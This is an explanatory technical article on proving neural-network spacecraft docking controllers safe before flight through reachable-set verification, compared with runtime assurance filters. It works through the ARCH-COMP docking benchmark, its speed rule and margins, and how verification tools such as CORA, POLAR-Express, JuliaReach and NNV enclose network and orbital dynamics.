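# Proving a neural spacecraft docking policy safe before flight, compared with filtering it at runtime

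## Learned docking controllers and two ways to make them safe

Spacecraft docking is the manoeuvre in which one spacecraft approaches another in orbit and joins it, for instance to refuel or repair it. Only the approaching spacecraft, called the *deputy*, has to fly actively; the passive one is called the *chief*. The deputy steers with small thrusters and must arrive slowly. In the usual research version of the task, it counts as having crashed if it moves through the docking region faster than 0.2 metres per second, which is far below walking pace. A crash is expensive because building and launching a spacecraft costs on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how a spacecraft called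 DART suffered a series of faults in 2005 and ran into the satellite it was approaching. DART flew pre-programmed software with no learned components.

Most such missions still use classical control laws, with people on the ground monitoring and adjusting. Learned controllers are appealing partly because they could reduce that work and partly because they need little computing power on board, since the heavy computation happens during training on Earth. Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar (2020), in *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one, tested it on a simulated version of the Apollo docking manoeuvre, and listed its low onboard computing demand among its advantages.

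### How reward produces a policy

A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state to an action. For docking in a plane, the state is four numbers (the deputy's position relative to the chief along two axes, and its velocity along the same axes) and the action is two numbers, the thrust along each axis. A neural network policy's behaviour depends on its weights. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification software that includes a docking policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. This network has roughly 67,000 weights. They aren't written by hand, and a person can't tell by reading them whether the policy keeps the deputy under a speed limit.

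Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error in a simulator. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024) describes a typical version for docking in three dimensions. The simulator puts the deputy 100 to 150 metres from the chief with a random velocity. Each second, the policy outputs a thrust, the simulator moves the deputy, and a formula converts the result into a score called the *reward*. The actions are close to random at first. The training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. Each policy trained for 5 million one-second steps, or about 58 days of simulated flight.

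The reward in that study has six parts. The policy gains 1 point for docking and loses 1 for crashing. It gains a little for getting closer to the chief and loses a little for burning fuel. It also loses 0.01 for every second in flight. When the deputy exceeds a speed limit that falls as it nears the chief, the policy loses 0.01 times the excess speed in metres per second.

A deputy flying 0.1 metres per second over the limit loses 0.001 points for that second, but it loses ten times as much for each second in flight, and speeding shortens the trip. Training on this reward therefore discourages speeding only weakly and does not forbid it. A designer could raise the speeding penalty, and probably should if speeding persists, but the limit would still be one term in a sum that the algorithm tries to maximise.

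### What test runs can show

The obvious response is to freeze the trained policy and test it in many simulated flights. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this for networks of several sizes, all trained the same way. They tested each network in 4,000 random trials, with the spacecraft starting at rest within 10 metres of the chief along each axis.

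| Neurons in each hidden layer | Runs that kept the speed limit | Runs that docked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% |

The networks learn to dock easily but have trouble staying within the limit. A bigger network doesn't reliably help, since the one with 200 neurons per layer did worse than the one with 64. Testing is useful because it exposes the bad networks at once, but it can mislead if the tester stops early. A policy that stays within the limit in 92% of runs has a better than one in three chance of passing 12 random trials without a failure.

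The network with two layers of 64 neurons each passed all 4,000 test runs. If future starts come from the same random distribution as the tests, this result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 1,300 starts lead to a violation. It does not rule out a violation from some untested start.

Adding simulation runs improves coverage slowly, because the starting states form a continuum in four dimensions. In the competition's docking problem, the deputy may begin anywhere in a square 36 metres on a side, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second along each axis. A thousand starts spread evenly over that range lie about 6 metres apart in position and 0.1 metres per second apart in velocity. Shrinking the spacing to a centimetre and a millimetre per second would take some four trillion runs and still leave untested states in between. Nearby starts usually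 lead to similar flights, but simulation does not establish how much the flight can change between one tested start and the next.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, sampled flights of the competition's policy and found every one safe when the deputy started in the region they wanted to certify. When the deputy started on a circle of radius 130 metres around the chief, 4.8% of 1,000 flights under the same policy were unsafe. Safe flights from one region are therefore little evidence of safety in another. They also don't prove that the policy is safe in the region where they were sampled, and the policy remains unverified.

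The other result comes from *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), which searched for bad behaviour with a neural-network verifier, a formal-methods program that looks for any input violating a stated property instead of trying inputs one at a time. On an earlier docking policy, it found a starting point about 0.7 metres from the chief, with the deputy almost at rest, from which the policy first drove the deputy steadily away and turned it round only after many steps. The deputy did not crash and did head back, but this is strange behaviour from a starting point that looks harmless, a quarter of a metre outside the docking region.

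### Proving the policy before flight

The first remedy is to analyze sets of flights instead of single test flights. This method starts from the *initial set*, which contains every starting position and velocity the claim should cover, and computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the spacecraft can reach from there. If no state in the reachable set breaks the speed limit, no flight from the initial set does, including flights that nobody simulated.

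This calculation has to cover the *closed loop*, in which the policy and the spacecraft's motion affect each other. The policy reads the state and sets a thrust, the thrust holds for one second while the deputy moves, and the policy then reads the new state. Checking the network alone would miss most of what matters, because a dangerous command can come well before the damage. Suppose the deputy is 1 metre from the docking region and closing at 0.5 metres per second along one axis. Its thrusters push with at most 1 newton per axis on a mass of 12 kilograms, so braking to 0.2 metres per second takes about 1.3 metres. No command can now prevent the crash, because the policy made its mistake several seconds earlier.

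Computing the reachable set exactly is usually infeasible. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may still be safe, because the true reachable set may not include them.

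A verifier can therefore return three verdicts. It returns *verified* if the over-approximation stays clear of every forbidden state, *falsified* if it finds a counterexample, which is a single actual flight from the initial set that breaks the rule, and *unknown* otherwise. No number of good flights can verify a claim. An ordinary simulation only approximates the motion, so a simulated violation needs to be checked before it counts as a counterexample. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, starts by simulating random runs, and if a run breaks the rule, it recomputes that run with sets before declaring the claim false.

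An "unknown" verdict can result from an imprecise verification tool as well as from an unsafe controller. For the competition's docking problem, Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations suggest the controller is correct, but that the tool JuliaReach is not precise enough to prove it for the full initial set. Kresse and colleagues found the same ambiguity when steering a small car past obstacles. A thousand sampled drives were all safe, yet their set computation indicated a possible violation after three time steps. They say this may reflect rare behaviour that sampling missed, or only the slack in the over-approximation. An engineer with an unknown verdict cannot yet claim the guarantee and has no specific failure to fix.

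What the proof establishes also depends on the kind of property. Keeping the speed limit is a *safety* property, which holds if a bad state never occurs, and reaching the chief is a *liveness* property, which holds if a good state eventually occurs. A controller can do well on one and badly on the other. The smallest network in the table above never broke the limit in 4,000 trials but docked in only a tenth of them. A safety violation shows up in finite time, when the deputy exceeds the limit. A liveness violation is a flight that never docks, so no finite period of observation can strictly establish one. Computing where the deputy can be over a fixed number of seconds suits safety well, but it can prove that the deputy always docks only if every flight does so within that time.

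### Filtering the policy in flight

The second method checks the policy's commands before they reach the thrusters, without proving the policy itself safe. The check works like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. The instructor does not need to know how the pupil makes decisions, only whether the car can still stop in time, and brakes before it is too late.

A *runtime filter*, which aerospace engineers call *runtime assurance*, checks each thrust command from the policy against the deputy's current state. If the command keeps the deputy within the safety constraints, the filter passes it to the thrusters unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adjusts or replaces it. Some filters hand over to a *backup controller*, a simple controller that engineers have already analysed and trust. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the method works with any primary controller, including a human operator,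 and is most useful when the primary controller is too complex to verify completely at design time. Spacecraft already use a related but cruder method called "safe mode", which responds to a fault by trying to charge the batteries and restore contact with the ground.

Filtering still requires a proof that the filter recognises danger early enough and that its substitute command works. This proof has the advantage of covering a comparatively small and readable piece of software instead of 67,000 weights, and it still holds if the policy is retrained. However, the filter has to run on the flight computer at every step, and each intervention replaces the command the policy chose. A filter for the speed limit also does not by itself ensure docking, because if it kept overriding the policy, the deputy could stay slow and never arrive.

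Winget (2025) reports in *U.S. Naval Research Laboratory Wins Best Paper Award at International Space Robotics* that the laboratory's team made the first successful in-space demonstration of reinforcement-learning control on a free-flying robot, using NASA's Astrobee aboard the International Space Station. The team's own paper, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), adds that the first docking attempt failed. The position error grew past a preset threshold, so the software automatically switched from the learned policy to the robot's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A second attempt succeeded. This simple runtime safeguard worked on that flight, but the team considers verifiable guarantees for the policy itself a matter for future research.

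Unlike such a safeguard, a proof obtained on the ground adds nothing to the flight software and leaves the policy's behaviour as trained. But the proof covers only the initial set and spacecraft model it used, and a verifier may return "unknown" for a policy that is safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe an effort within a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme to find out whether engineers could verify a docking network directly, without relying on runtime assurance for safety. The practical question is when such a proof can replace the filter.

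## Stating exactly what has to be proved

A proof can replace the filter only for the claim it establishes, so engineers have to write that claim down before they run a verifier. The competition's docking benchmark is a convenient claim to study because several tools have attempted it and its definition has stayed the same. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) defines it exactly as Sasaki and colleagues do four years later. The benchmark combines equations of motion, one trained policy, an initial set, a time horizon and a speed rule. Changing any of these affects how hard the proof is and how useful it is.

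### The equations of motion

The benchmark gives the deputy's position in a frame that travels with the chief, known as Hill's frame. The chief sits at the origin, the x axis points directly away from the Earth, and the y axis points in the direction of the chief's orbital motion. The frame turns once per orbit, so an unpowered deputy generally drifts along a curve in it. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, a standard approximation for two spacecraft close together, give the deputy's acceleration along each axis:

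ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + u₁/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + u₂/m

One dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration. The deputy's mass m is 12 kilograms, and u₁ and u₂ are the thrusts in newtons. The constant n is the chief's *mean motion*, the angle it sweeps around the Earth each second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines n as 2π divided by the orbital period, so the benchmark's value of 0.001027 radians per second means one orbit takes about 102 minutes.

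The term 3n²x acts on a deputy that is higher or lower than the chief. Gravity is slightly weaker and the centrifugal effect slightly stronger on a higher deputy, so it accelerates further upwards, and a lower one accelerates downwards. At a height of 106 metres, the top of the benchmark's starting range, the acceleration is about 0.0003 m/s². The y equation has no matching term, because a deputy at rest directly ahead of the chief stays where it is.

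The terms 2nẏ and −2nẋ are the Coriolis effect of the turning frame. Together they act at right angles to the deputy's velocity, so they bend its path without changing its speed. The remaining terms come from the thrust. A full thrust of 1 newton along an axis accelerates the deputy at 0.083 m/s², about 90 times the largest orbital acceleration in the initial set.

The equations of motion are the easy half of the closed loop to verify. They are linear, and Mandal and colleagues write out their exact solution for periods of constant thrust. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) lists several simplifying assumptions behind the equations, including a circular orbit, spacecraft that behave as point masses, and a separation far smaller than the distance to the Earth. Any proof about the equations depends on these assumptions.

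### The policy and where it came from

The policy has two hidden layers of 256 units each, and a linear layer turns their output into two thrusts. Each hidden unit applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The benchmark also adds input and output scaling to the network as extra linear layers, so a verifier can load the whole controller as one network.

The claim to be proved includes the one-second hold on each thrust command. One of the competition's tools, immrax, does not support this hold and models the policy as if it adjusted the thrust continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different closed loop.

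Hobbs and colleagues trace the training environment back through a series of docking problems. In the first, the spacecraft could thrust along only one axis of its body and had a single reaction wheel for turning. The team then put together a set of environments with three docking tasks: the original single-axis problem, one in a plane, and one in three dimensions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022) introduced the set on the grounds that aerospace had no standard training environments and that many environments in other fields lacked safety constraints. It lists neural network verification among the intended uses.

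The planar docking task entered the competition in the same year, 2022, when the number of benchmarks rose from seven to ten.

The competition's policy trained in a slightly modified version of the original environment. In the original, according to Mandal and colleagues, the policy receives the deputy's position, velocity, current speed and current speed limit. The competition's policy receives only the four numbers that give the deputy's position and velocity. The speed and speed limit can be computed from those numbers, so the policy loses no information, and the verifier no longer has to bound two square roots before the network's first layer. Mandal and colleagues removed the same two inputs from their own docking policy for a different reason. They thought a policy that observes the speed limit is more likely to learn irregular flight paths.

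The competition's version also limits thrust differently. The original environment uses hard clipping, which cuts any excessive command to the maximum. The competition's version uses a soft tanh clip, which levels off smoothly as the command approaches the maximum, so the verifier doesn't have to handle a sharp corner at each end of the thrust range. Both changes make this policy easier to analyse, but a proof about it does not cover a policy trained in the original environment.

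### The speed rule

The rule limits the deputy's speed relative to the chief:

√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

The speed may not exceed 0.2 m/s plus 2n times the distance. The limit rises by about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance, to about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres.

In 2021, Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier version of the speed limit to make the deputy slow down as it approaches. The limit at the chief was also 0.2 m/s, but the slope was 4n, and they applied it at distances of up to 10 kilometres. By July 2022, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* used the present slope of 2n.

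The geometry in the 2021 paper suggests why 2n is a natural choice. With the right velocity, a deputy can travel around the chief on a closed ellipse indefinitely without using fuel, which makes such ellipses useful as parking orbits after a fault. The deputy moves fastest where it passes closest to the chief, and for an ellipse in the orbital plane, its speed there is exactly 2n times its distance. A rule with a slope of 2n therefore permits every such ellipse in the plane, with 0.2 m/s to spare, while any smaller slope would forbid the large ones.

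A good controller should be able to keep this rule easily. Dunlap and colleagues derive the acceleration a controller needs to keep a deputy within such a limit at all times. With the benchmark's slope and a distance of 150 metres, their formula gives about 0.0026 m/s². The thrusters can supply about thirty times as much, so if a flight from a legal start breaks the rule, the cause is not a lack of thrust.

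A deputy can obey the speed rule all the way in and still arrive too fast. In *Ablation Study*, the docking region has a radius of 20 metres, and the rule allows 0.24 m/s at its edge. A deputy that entered at that speed would count as crashed because it exceeded 0.2 m/s inside the region. In the published environment the radius is only 0.5 metres, so the speed allowed at the edge exceeds 0.2 m/s by only about 0.001 m/s.

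The rule also takes more work to verify than a requirement that the deputy stay inside a box, because it compares two square roots that together involve all four state variables. Some verifiers accept only linear constraints, so for those Mandal and colleagues replace the rule with a slightly stricter piecewise-linear version.

### The initial set and its thin margin

The deputy may start with x and y each anywhere from 70 to 106 metres, and with each velocity component anywhere from −0.28 to 0.28 m/s. The full claim is then:

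*For every start in this set, the closed loop satisfies the speed rule at every moment from 0 to 40 seconds.*

"Every moment" includes the time between the policy's decisions.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical reasons to prove a claim for a whole set of starting states: sensors do not measure the starting state exactly, and a mission may begin anywhere in some region. A larger set makes the proof more useful but tends to make the over-approximation looser.

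The benchmark's set spans distances of 99 to 150 metres from the chief, nearly the same range as the ring of 100 to 150 metres where training flights began in *Ablation Study*. But it covers only about 3% of that ring's area, and the rest needs its own proof. Even the opposite quadrant needs one, because training does not force the network to share the symmetry of the equations, in which reversing the position, velocity and thrust gives a mirror-image flight.

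The set also includes starts that nearly break the speed limit. The limit is lowest at the corner nearest the chief, where x and y are both 70 metres. The distance there is 99.0 metres, so the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 99.0, or about 0.4033 m/s. The fastest start has 0.28 m/s along both axes, a speed of √2 × 0.28, or about 0.3960 m/s. That leaves a margin of about 0.007 m/s, less than 2% of the limit.

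The margin is very sensitive to the velocity range and to the slope of the rule:

| Velocity range on each axis (m/s) | Slope of the rule | Limit at (70, 70) (m/s) | Fastest start (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.28 (benchmark) | 2n | 0.4033 | 0.3960 | 0.007 |
| ±0.14 | 2n | 0.4033 | 0.1980 | 0.205 |
| ±0.28 | 4n | 0.6067 | 0.3960 | 0.211 |
| ±0.29 | 2n | 0.4033 | 0.4101 | −0.007 |

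If the range were ±0.29, the claim would be false before the deputy moved, so the benchmark's range is close to the widest for which the claim can be true.

Suppose the deputy starts at the tight corner and flies straight towards the chief at 0.3960 m/s. If the policy commands no thrust, the limit falls faster than the deputy slows down, and the deputy breaks the rule after about 11 seconds. The policy has to brake before then, which is easy because one second of full thrust on both axes removes about 0.12 m/s. But if the first command pushes the deputy forward with more than about 6% of full thrust on each axis, the deputy breaks the rule before the policy reads the state again.

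A verifier has to rule this out for every start near the corner, and its own imprecision reduces the same margin. If it overestimates the deputy's speed there by more than 0.007 m/s, it cannot return "verified", even for a policy that brakes correctly every time. The margin is much larger over most of the set. A deputy at rest at the same corner has a margin of 0.40 m/s, and even the fastest start at the farthest corner has 0.11 m/s. Splitting the initial set into boxes can therefore help, because the verifier can concentrate its computation on those with small margins.

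Halving the velocity range is a cruder way to get a proof. It makes the starting margin 28 times larger, but the claim then covers only a quarter of the velocity combinations. Even the benchmark's full range covers only about 61% of the velocities that the rule allows at the nearest corner of the starting square, and 39% at the farthest. For example, a deputy moving at 0.35 m/s along a single axis obeys the rule everywhere in the square, but its velocity is outside the range.

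Going back to a slope of 4n would enlarge the margin about as much as halving the velocities, without removing any starting states. But it would weaken the guarantee, because the rule would then allow a deputy 99 metres away to fly at 0.6 m/s. For an engineer, relaxing the rule is probably worse than halving the velocities. A proof for a smaller set of starting states still applies to the rule the mission needs, and further proofs can cover the missing states.

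### What 40 seconds leaves out

The 40-second horizon covers 40 decisions by the policy. A short horizon helps the verifier because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so errors can build up. It also limits the benchmark to the opening of the flight.

A deputy that starts in the initial set and approaches the chief within the speed limit never exceeds about 0.51 m/s, the limit at the farthest corner, so it covers at most about 20 metres in 40 seconds. Since every start is at least 99 metres away, the deputy is still at least 79 metres from the chief at the end of the 40 seconds that the claim covers. This overstates how close it can get, because the limit falls as it approaches. A deputy that starts at the nearest corner and flies straight in at exactly the limit is still about 83 metres away after 40 seconds.

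So the benchmark proves nothing about contact, because no flight that satisfies the claim gets near the docking region in time, whether the region's radius is 0.5 metres or 20 metres. It also proves nothing about arrival, since a policy that stopped the deputy and held it there would satisfy the claim.

A single proof that covered every docking from this set would need a horizon more than eleven times as long as the benchmark's. Even flying at exactly the speed limit the whole way, a deputy needs at least 339 seconds to reach the 0.5-metre docking region from the nearest corner, and 451 seconds from the farthest. A policy that stays reasonably below the limit would need a still longer horizon.

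Engineers could instead join short proofs. If every state the deputy can be in after 40 seconds lies inside another initial set for which a verifier has proved the same rule, the two proofs together cover 80 seconds. The most convenient case would be an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. If every state in an invariant obeys the speed rule, a deputy that starts there obeys it for as long as it flies. Wang and colleagues caution that invariants are hard to compute for systems with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics. The benchmark's initial set cannot be an invariant for a policy that docks, because the deputy has to leave it to reach the chief. A chain of proofs would need new sets all the way to the chief, each with a lower speed limit.

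## How reachable sets are computed through the network and the orbital dynamics

A verifier computes the reachable states for the benchmark's 40 seconds one second at a time, starting each second from the set it computed for the end of the previous one. The hard part is keeping these sets small, because the verifier has to follow every state in them, including those the deputy can't actually reach.

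### One control period

One pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the deputy can be in when the policy reads it.
2. Bound the thrusts that the policy can command from those states.
3. Hold the thrust for 1 second. Compute a set that covers the deputy's motion throughout the second, and a smaller set for the end of it.
4. Check the speed rule for every state in the set that covers the whole second.
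5. Go back to step 1 with the end-of-second set.

Wang and colleagues present this loop as the usual scheme for neural network controllers in general. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that the loop is sound. The initial set contains every true starting state. If the set at one step contains every true state, so does the next, because it covers every state that can follow.

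For the motion in step 3, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, treat the thrusts as extra state variables that stay constant until the policy's next decision. The docking problem then has six variables instead of four. Leaving out the small orbital terms, the motion along one axis over the second is:

end position = start position + v + u/24

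end velocity = v + u/12

Here v is the starting velocity in m/s and u is the thrust in newtons. Full thrust shifts the end position by 0.042 metres. The full equations with the orbital terms are also linear in position, velocity and thrust, so the verifier can compute the reachable set at the end of the second without approximation if it represents sets in a form that a linear formula can transform exactly.

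The time between decisions needs a separate enclosure, as Xie and Alanwar point out, because a set computed for the end of the second does not cover the moments before it. For docking, this probably loses little precision. The acceleration is nearly constant during each second, so if a flight in the benchmark's region obeys the speed rule at both ends of a second, any violation in between is smaller than 0.0001 m/s.

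Checking the speed rule in step 4 can add further imprecision. The simplest check compares the highest speed in the set with the limit at the shortest distance, even if no state in the set has both. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their version of the docking problem by making the speed limit a fifth state variable, which changes as the deputy moves. The verifier then tracks the limit together with the position and velocity.

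### Ways to describe a set of states

A set contains infinitely many states, so the verifier needs a compact description of it. The simplest one gives an *interval*, a lower and an upper bound, for each variable. In four dimensions, this is a box described by eight numbers. Boxes take very little computation, but they can't represent a relation between variables, such as the fastest states also being the farthest away.

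This limitation matters even when the thrusters are off. Suppose only the Coriolis terms act on the deputy, turning its velocity by about 0.002 radians each second. The true set of velocities is a slowly rotating square. An interval box has to stay upright, so each second the verifier draws a new upright square around the turned one, and the new square is 0.2% wider. After ten seconds, its corners have a speed of 0.404 m/s, which is above the limit of 0.403 m/s at the nearest corner of the starting square, although no flight has gained speed. Wang and colleagues describe this build-up, known as the *wrapping effect*, as a main source of error in interval calculations.

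A *zonotope* avoids the problem by describing each state with a formula:

state = c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1

The vector c is the centre of the set, and each vector g, called a *generator*, is a direction in which the set extends. To rotate or stretch a zonotope, the verifier applies the same linear formula to c and to each g, and the result is exact. The β symbols also show which quantities vary together. If the same β appears in the formulas for the velocity and the thrust, choosing a value for it fixes its contribution to both.

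A neural network can bend a set into a nonconvex shape, which a zonotope cannot represent exactly because zonotopes are always convex. A *polynomial zonotope* can represent such a shape because it also allows powers and products of some of the symbols. For example, the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form a curved arc. Any zonotope that contains this arc must also contain the space between the arc and the straight line joining its ends.

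In a *star set*, the coefficients of the generators must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so a star set can exclude corners that a zonotope would include. Star sets suit networks made of *ReLU* units, which output zero for a negative input and return a positive input unchanged. A verifier can compute the output of a ReLU network exactly by splitting the set wherever a unit's input can be on either side of zero. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this can produce up to 2^v sets for a network with v neurons. The docking policy has tanh units, which have no straight pieces to split along, so a verifier has to approximate its output.

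A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an error interval. Its main variables are the coordinates of the starting state, so the Taylor model for the velocity after 12 seconds gives that velocity as a function of the starting state, accurate to within the interval. The polynomials take a lot of computation, and the wrapping effect can widen the error intervals.

### Enclosing a tanh unit

Each neuron in the policy first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which zonotopes handle exactly, and then applies tanh. To enclose the tanh, the verifier finds the lowest and highest values, l and u, that the weighted sum can take over the current set. It then traps the curve between two parallel lines. Kochdumper and colleagues give the formulas for a standard version:

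slope a = the smaller of tanh′(l) and tanh′(u)

middle line = a·x + ½(tanh(u) + tanh(l) − a(u + l))

error either way = ½(tanh(u) − tanh(l) − a(u − l))

This works because tanh is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so its slope between l and u is never smaller than a. The curve minus a line of slope a therefore never decreases from l to u. As a result, a line of slope a through the left end of the curve stays at or below it, and one through the right end stays at or above it.

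The width of the band depends heavily on the range of inputs:

| Range of the weighted sum | Slope | Error either way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 to 3 | 0.010 | 0.965 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.420 | 0.342 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.069 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.940 | 0.010 |

For the widest range, the band barely narrows the possible outputs, since tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Halving the range from ±1 to ±0.5 cuts the error by a factor of about five, and halving the range again cuts the error by another factor of seven. Smaller starting sets therefore give much tighter bounds on the policy.

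Curved bounds are tighter than straight ones over the same range. Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic to sampled points of the curve, then bound the largest gap between the quadratic and the curve. Other tools use a Taylor expansion, which matches the curve closely around one point. Xie and Alanwar prove that Taylor expansions stop working over wide ranges for a class of functions that includes tanh. The expansion of tanh around zero converges only out to about ±1.57, and beyond that, adding terms eventually makes it worse. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole range at once and have no such limit, although wider ranges need more terms. In their closed-loop tests, switching to Chebyshev polynomials was enough to change some verdicts from unknown to proved.

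The verifier has to track approximation errors whichever bounds it uses. In a zonotope, each unit's error becomes a new generator with its own symbol. The docking policy has 512 tanh units, so 40 seconds of flight would add 20,480 symbols. Verifiers limit the number by merging small generators into a box, but this discards the dependencies that those symbols recorded.

### What happens when the link to the thrust is lost

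A much simpler controller shows how costly a lost link can be. Suppose the deputy moves along one axis with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s, and the controller brakes in proportion to the velocity, commanding a thrust of −1.2 newtons for each metre per second. With a mass of 12 kilograms, the velocity after one second is:

v − 1.2v/12 = 0.9v

The velocity shrinks by 10% every second, so after 40 seconds it lies within ±0.004 m/s.

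Now suppose the verifier uses intervals and computes the thrust separately from the velocity. The thrust lies between −0.336 and 0.336 newtons, so it can change the velocity by up to 0.028 m/s either way. Adding this to a velocity range of ±0.28 m/s gives ±0.308 m/s. The computed range has grown by 10% because it includes the case where the deputy is moving forwards at 0.28 m/s and the controller pushes it forwards with 0.336 newtons. The controller would never do that, but the intervals don't record which thrust goes with which velocity.

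The error compounds each second:

| Seconds | True range (m/s) | Intervals (m/s) | Intervals, thrust capped at 1 N (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±0.252 | ±0.308 | ±0.308 |
| 4 | ±0.184 | ±0.410 | ±0.410 |
| 10 | ±0.098 | ±0.726 | ±0.726 |
| 20 | ±0.034 | ±1.88 | ±1.55 |
| 40 | ±0.004 | ±12.7 | ±3.21 |

The interval results are still valid over-approximations, but they are too loose to prove the speed rule. On two axes, the proof would fail even sooner. At the nearest corner of the benchmark's starting square, a range of ±0.308 m/s on each axis allows a speed of 0.436 m/s, which breaks the limit after one second.

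Keeping a symbol for the velocity solves the problem. The verifier writes the velocity as 0.28α, with α between −1 and 1, and the thrust as −0.336α. The new velocity is then:

0.28α − 0.028α = 0.252α

The two terms partly cancel because they contain the same α. After 40 seconds, the result is about 0.004α, which gives the true range exactly.

A real policy isn't exactly linear, so its thrust would be something like −1.2v plus an error. If the error is at most 0.1 newtons, each second adds at most 0.0083 m/s to the computed range, while braking removes 10% of it. After 40 seconds, the range is ±0.086 m/s, which is about 20 times too wide but still far below the speed limit. A verifier can therefore use a fairly loose enclosure of the network, as long as the enclosure keeps the link between thrust and velocity and the policy does slow the deputy down.

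### How the tools differ

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the motion. When it combines the set of states with the set of thrusts, it keeps the symbols they share, which preserves the cancellation in the one-axis example. When there are too many generators, CORA merges some of them and loses some of the dependence between state and thrust.

Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, uses Taylor models throughout. For each activation function, it can use either a Taylor polynomial or a *Bernstein polynomial*, which it builds from the function's values at evenly spaced points. It chooses after combining each polynomial with the uncertainty in the unit's input, because the polynomial that fits the function best doesn't always give the smallest final error. In one example, the polynomial that fit better gave a final error of about ±0.047, while the other gave ±0.025. POLAR-Express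 also carries error intervals through the linear parts of the layers as symbols, which reduces the wrapping effect.

Wang and colleagues classify CORA as a tool that computes only the range of reachable states, because its symbols do not stand for the initial state. Kochdumper and colleagues emphasise that CORA preserves dependencies. These descriptions can both be right, because CORA keeps the link between the current state and the thrust, while POLAR-Express is designed to also keep the link between the current state and the initial state.

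JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the motion, so it has to convert between them in every control period. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, explain that each such conversion loses dependency information and that the accumulated error can quickly make the result useless. Their method tries to make the conversion more precise, but Kochdumper and colleagues still list lost dependencies as JuliaReach's main bottleneck. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) proposes avoiding this loss with one kind of symbolic zonotope for the whole loop, which preserves the linear links between the system and its controller.

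NNV uses star sets for the network. According to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, it uses CORA to compute the motion of plants with nonlinear dynamics. Wang and colleagues classify NNV as a tool that computes only ranges.

CROWN-Reach bounds each thrust between two linear functions of the state. It obtains these functions by working through the network and replacing each activation with straight-line bounds. It describes the motion with Taylor models and combines them symbolically with the linear functions. The symbolic combination is important. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler pairing of a closely related network verifier with the same Taylor model library, and they classify this pairing as computing only ranges. It returned "unknown" in all 13 tests with two state variables, while POLAR-Express settled all 13 in under ten seconds each.

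immrax turns the problem into a single simulation of a larger system. In its interval version, the variables of this larger system are the lower and upper bounds of the original ones, so docking would need eight. One simulated flight of the bounds then encloses all the real flights. immrax also bounds the network with linear functions of the state, so it can keep some of the link to the thrust, but a box still can't describe a tilted set. A newer version uses polytopes, which are sets with flat faces in chosen directions, and moves them along with a central flight.

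*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, which copies the policy and the dynamics for each time step and joins the copies into a single graph. The 40 seconds of the docking problem become something like one very deep network. CLIPPER first computes bounds through this graph using boxes, which is quick but discards all links between variables and between time steps. If the boxes are too loose to prove the claim, it returns to the steps where the check failed and computes linear bounds that run all the way from the initial state. It uses the boxes to set the range over which each linear bound has to hold.

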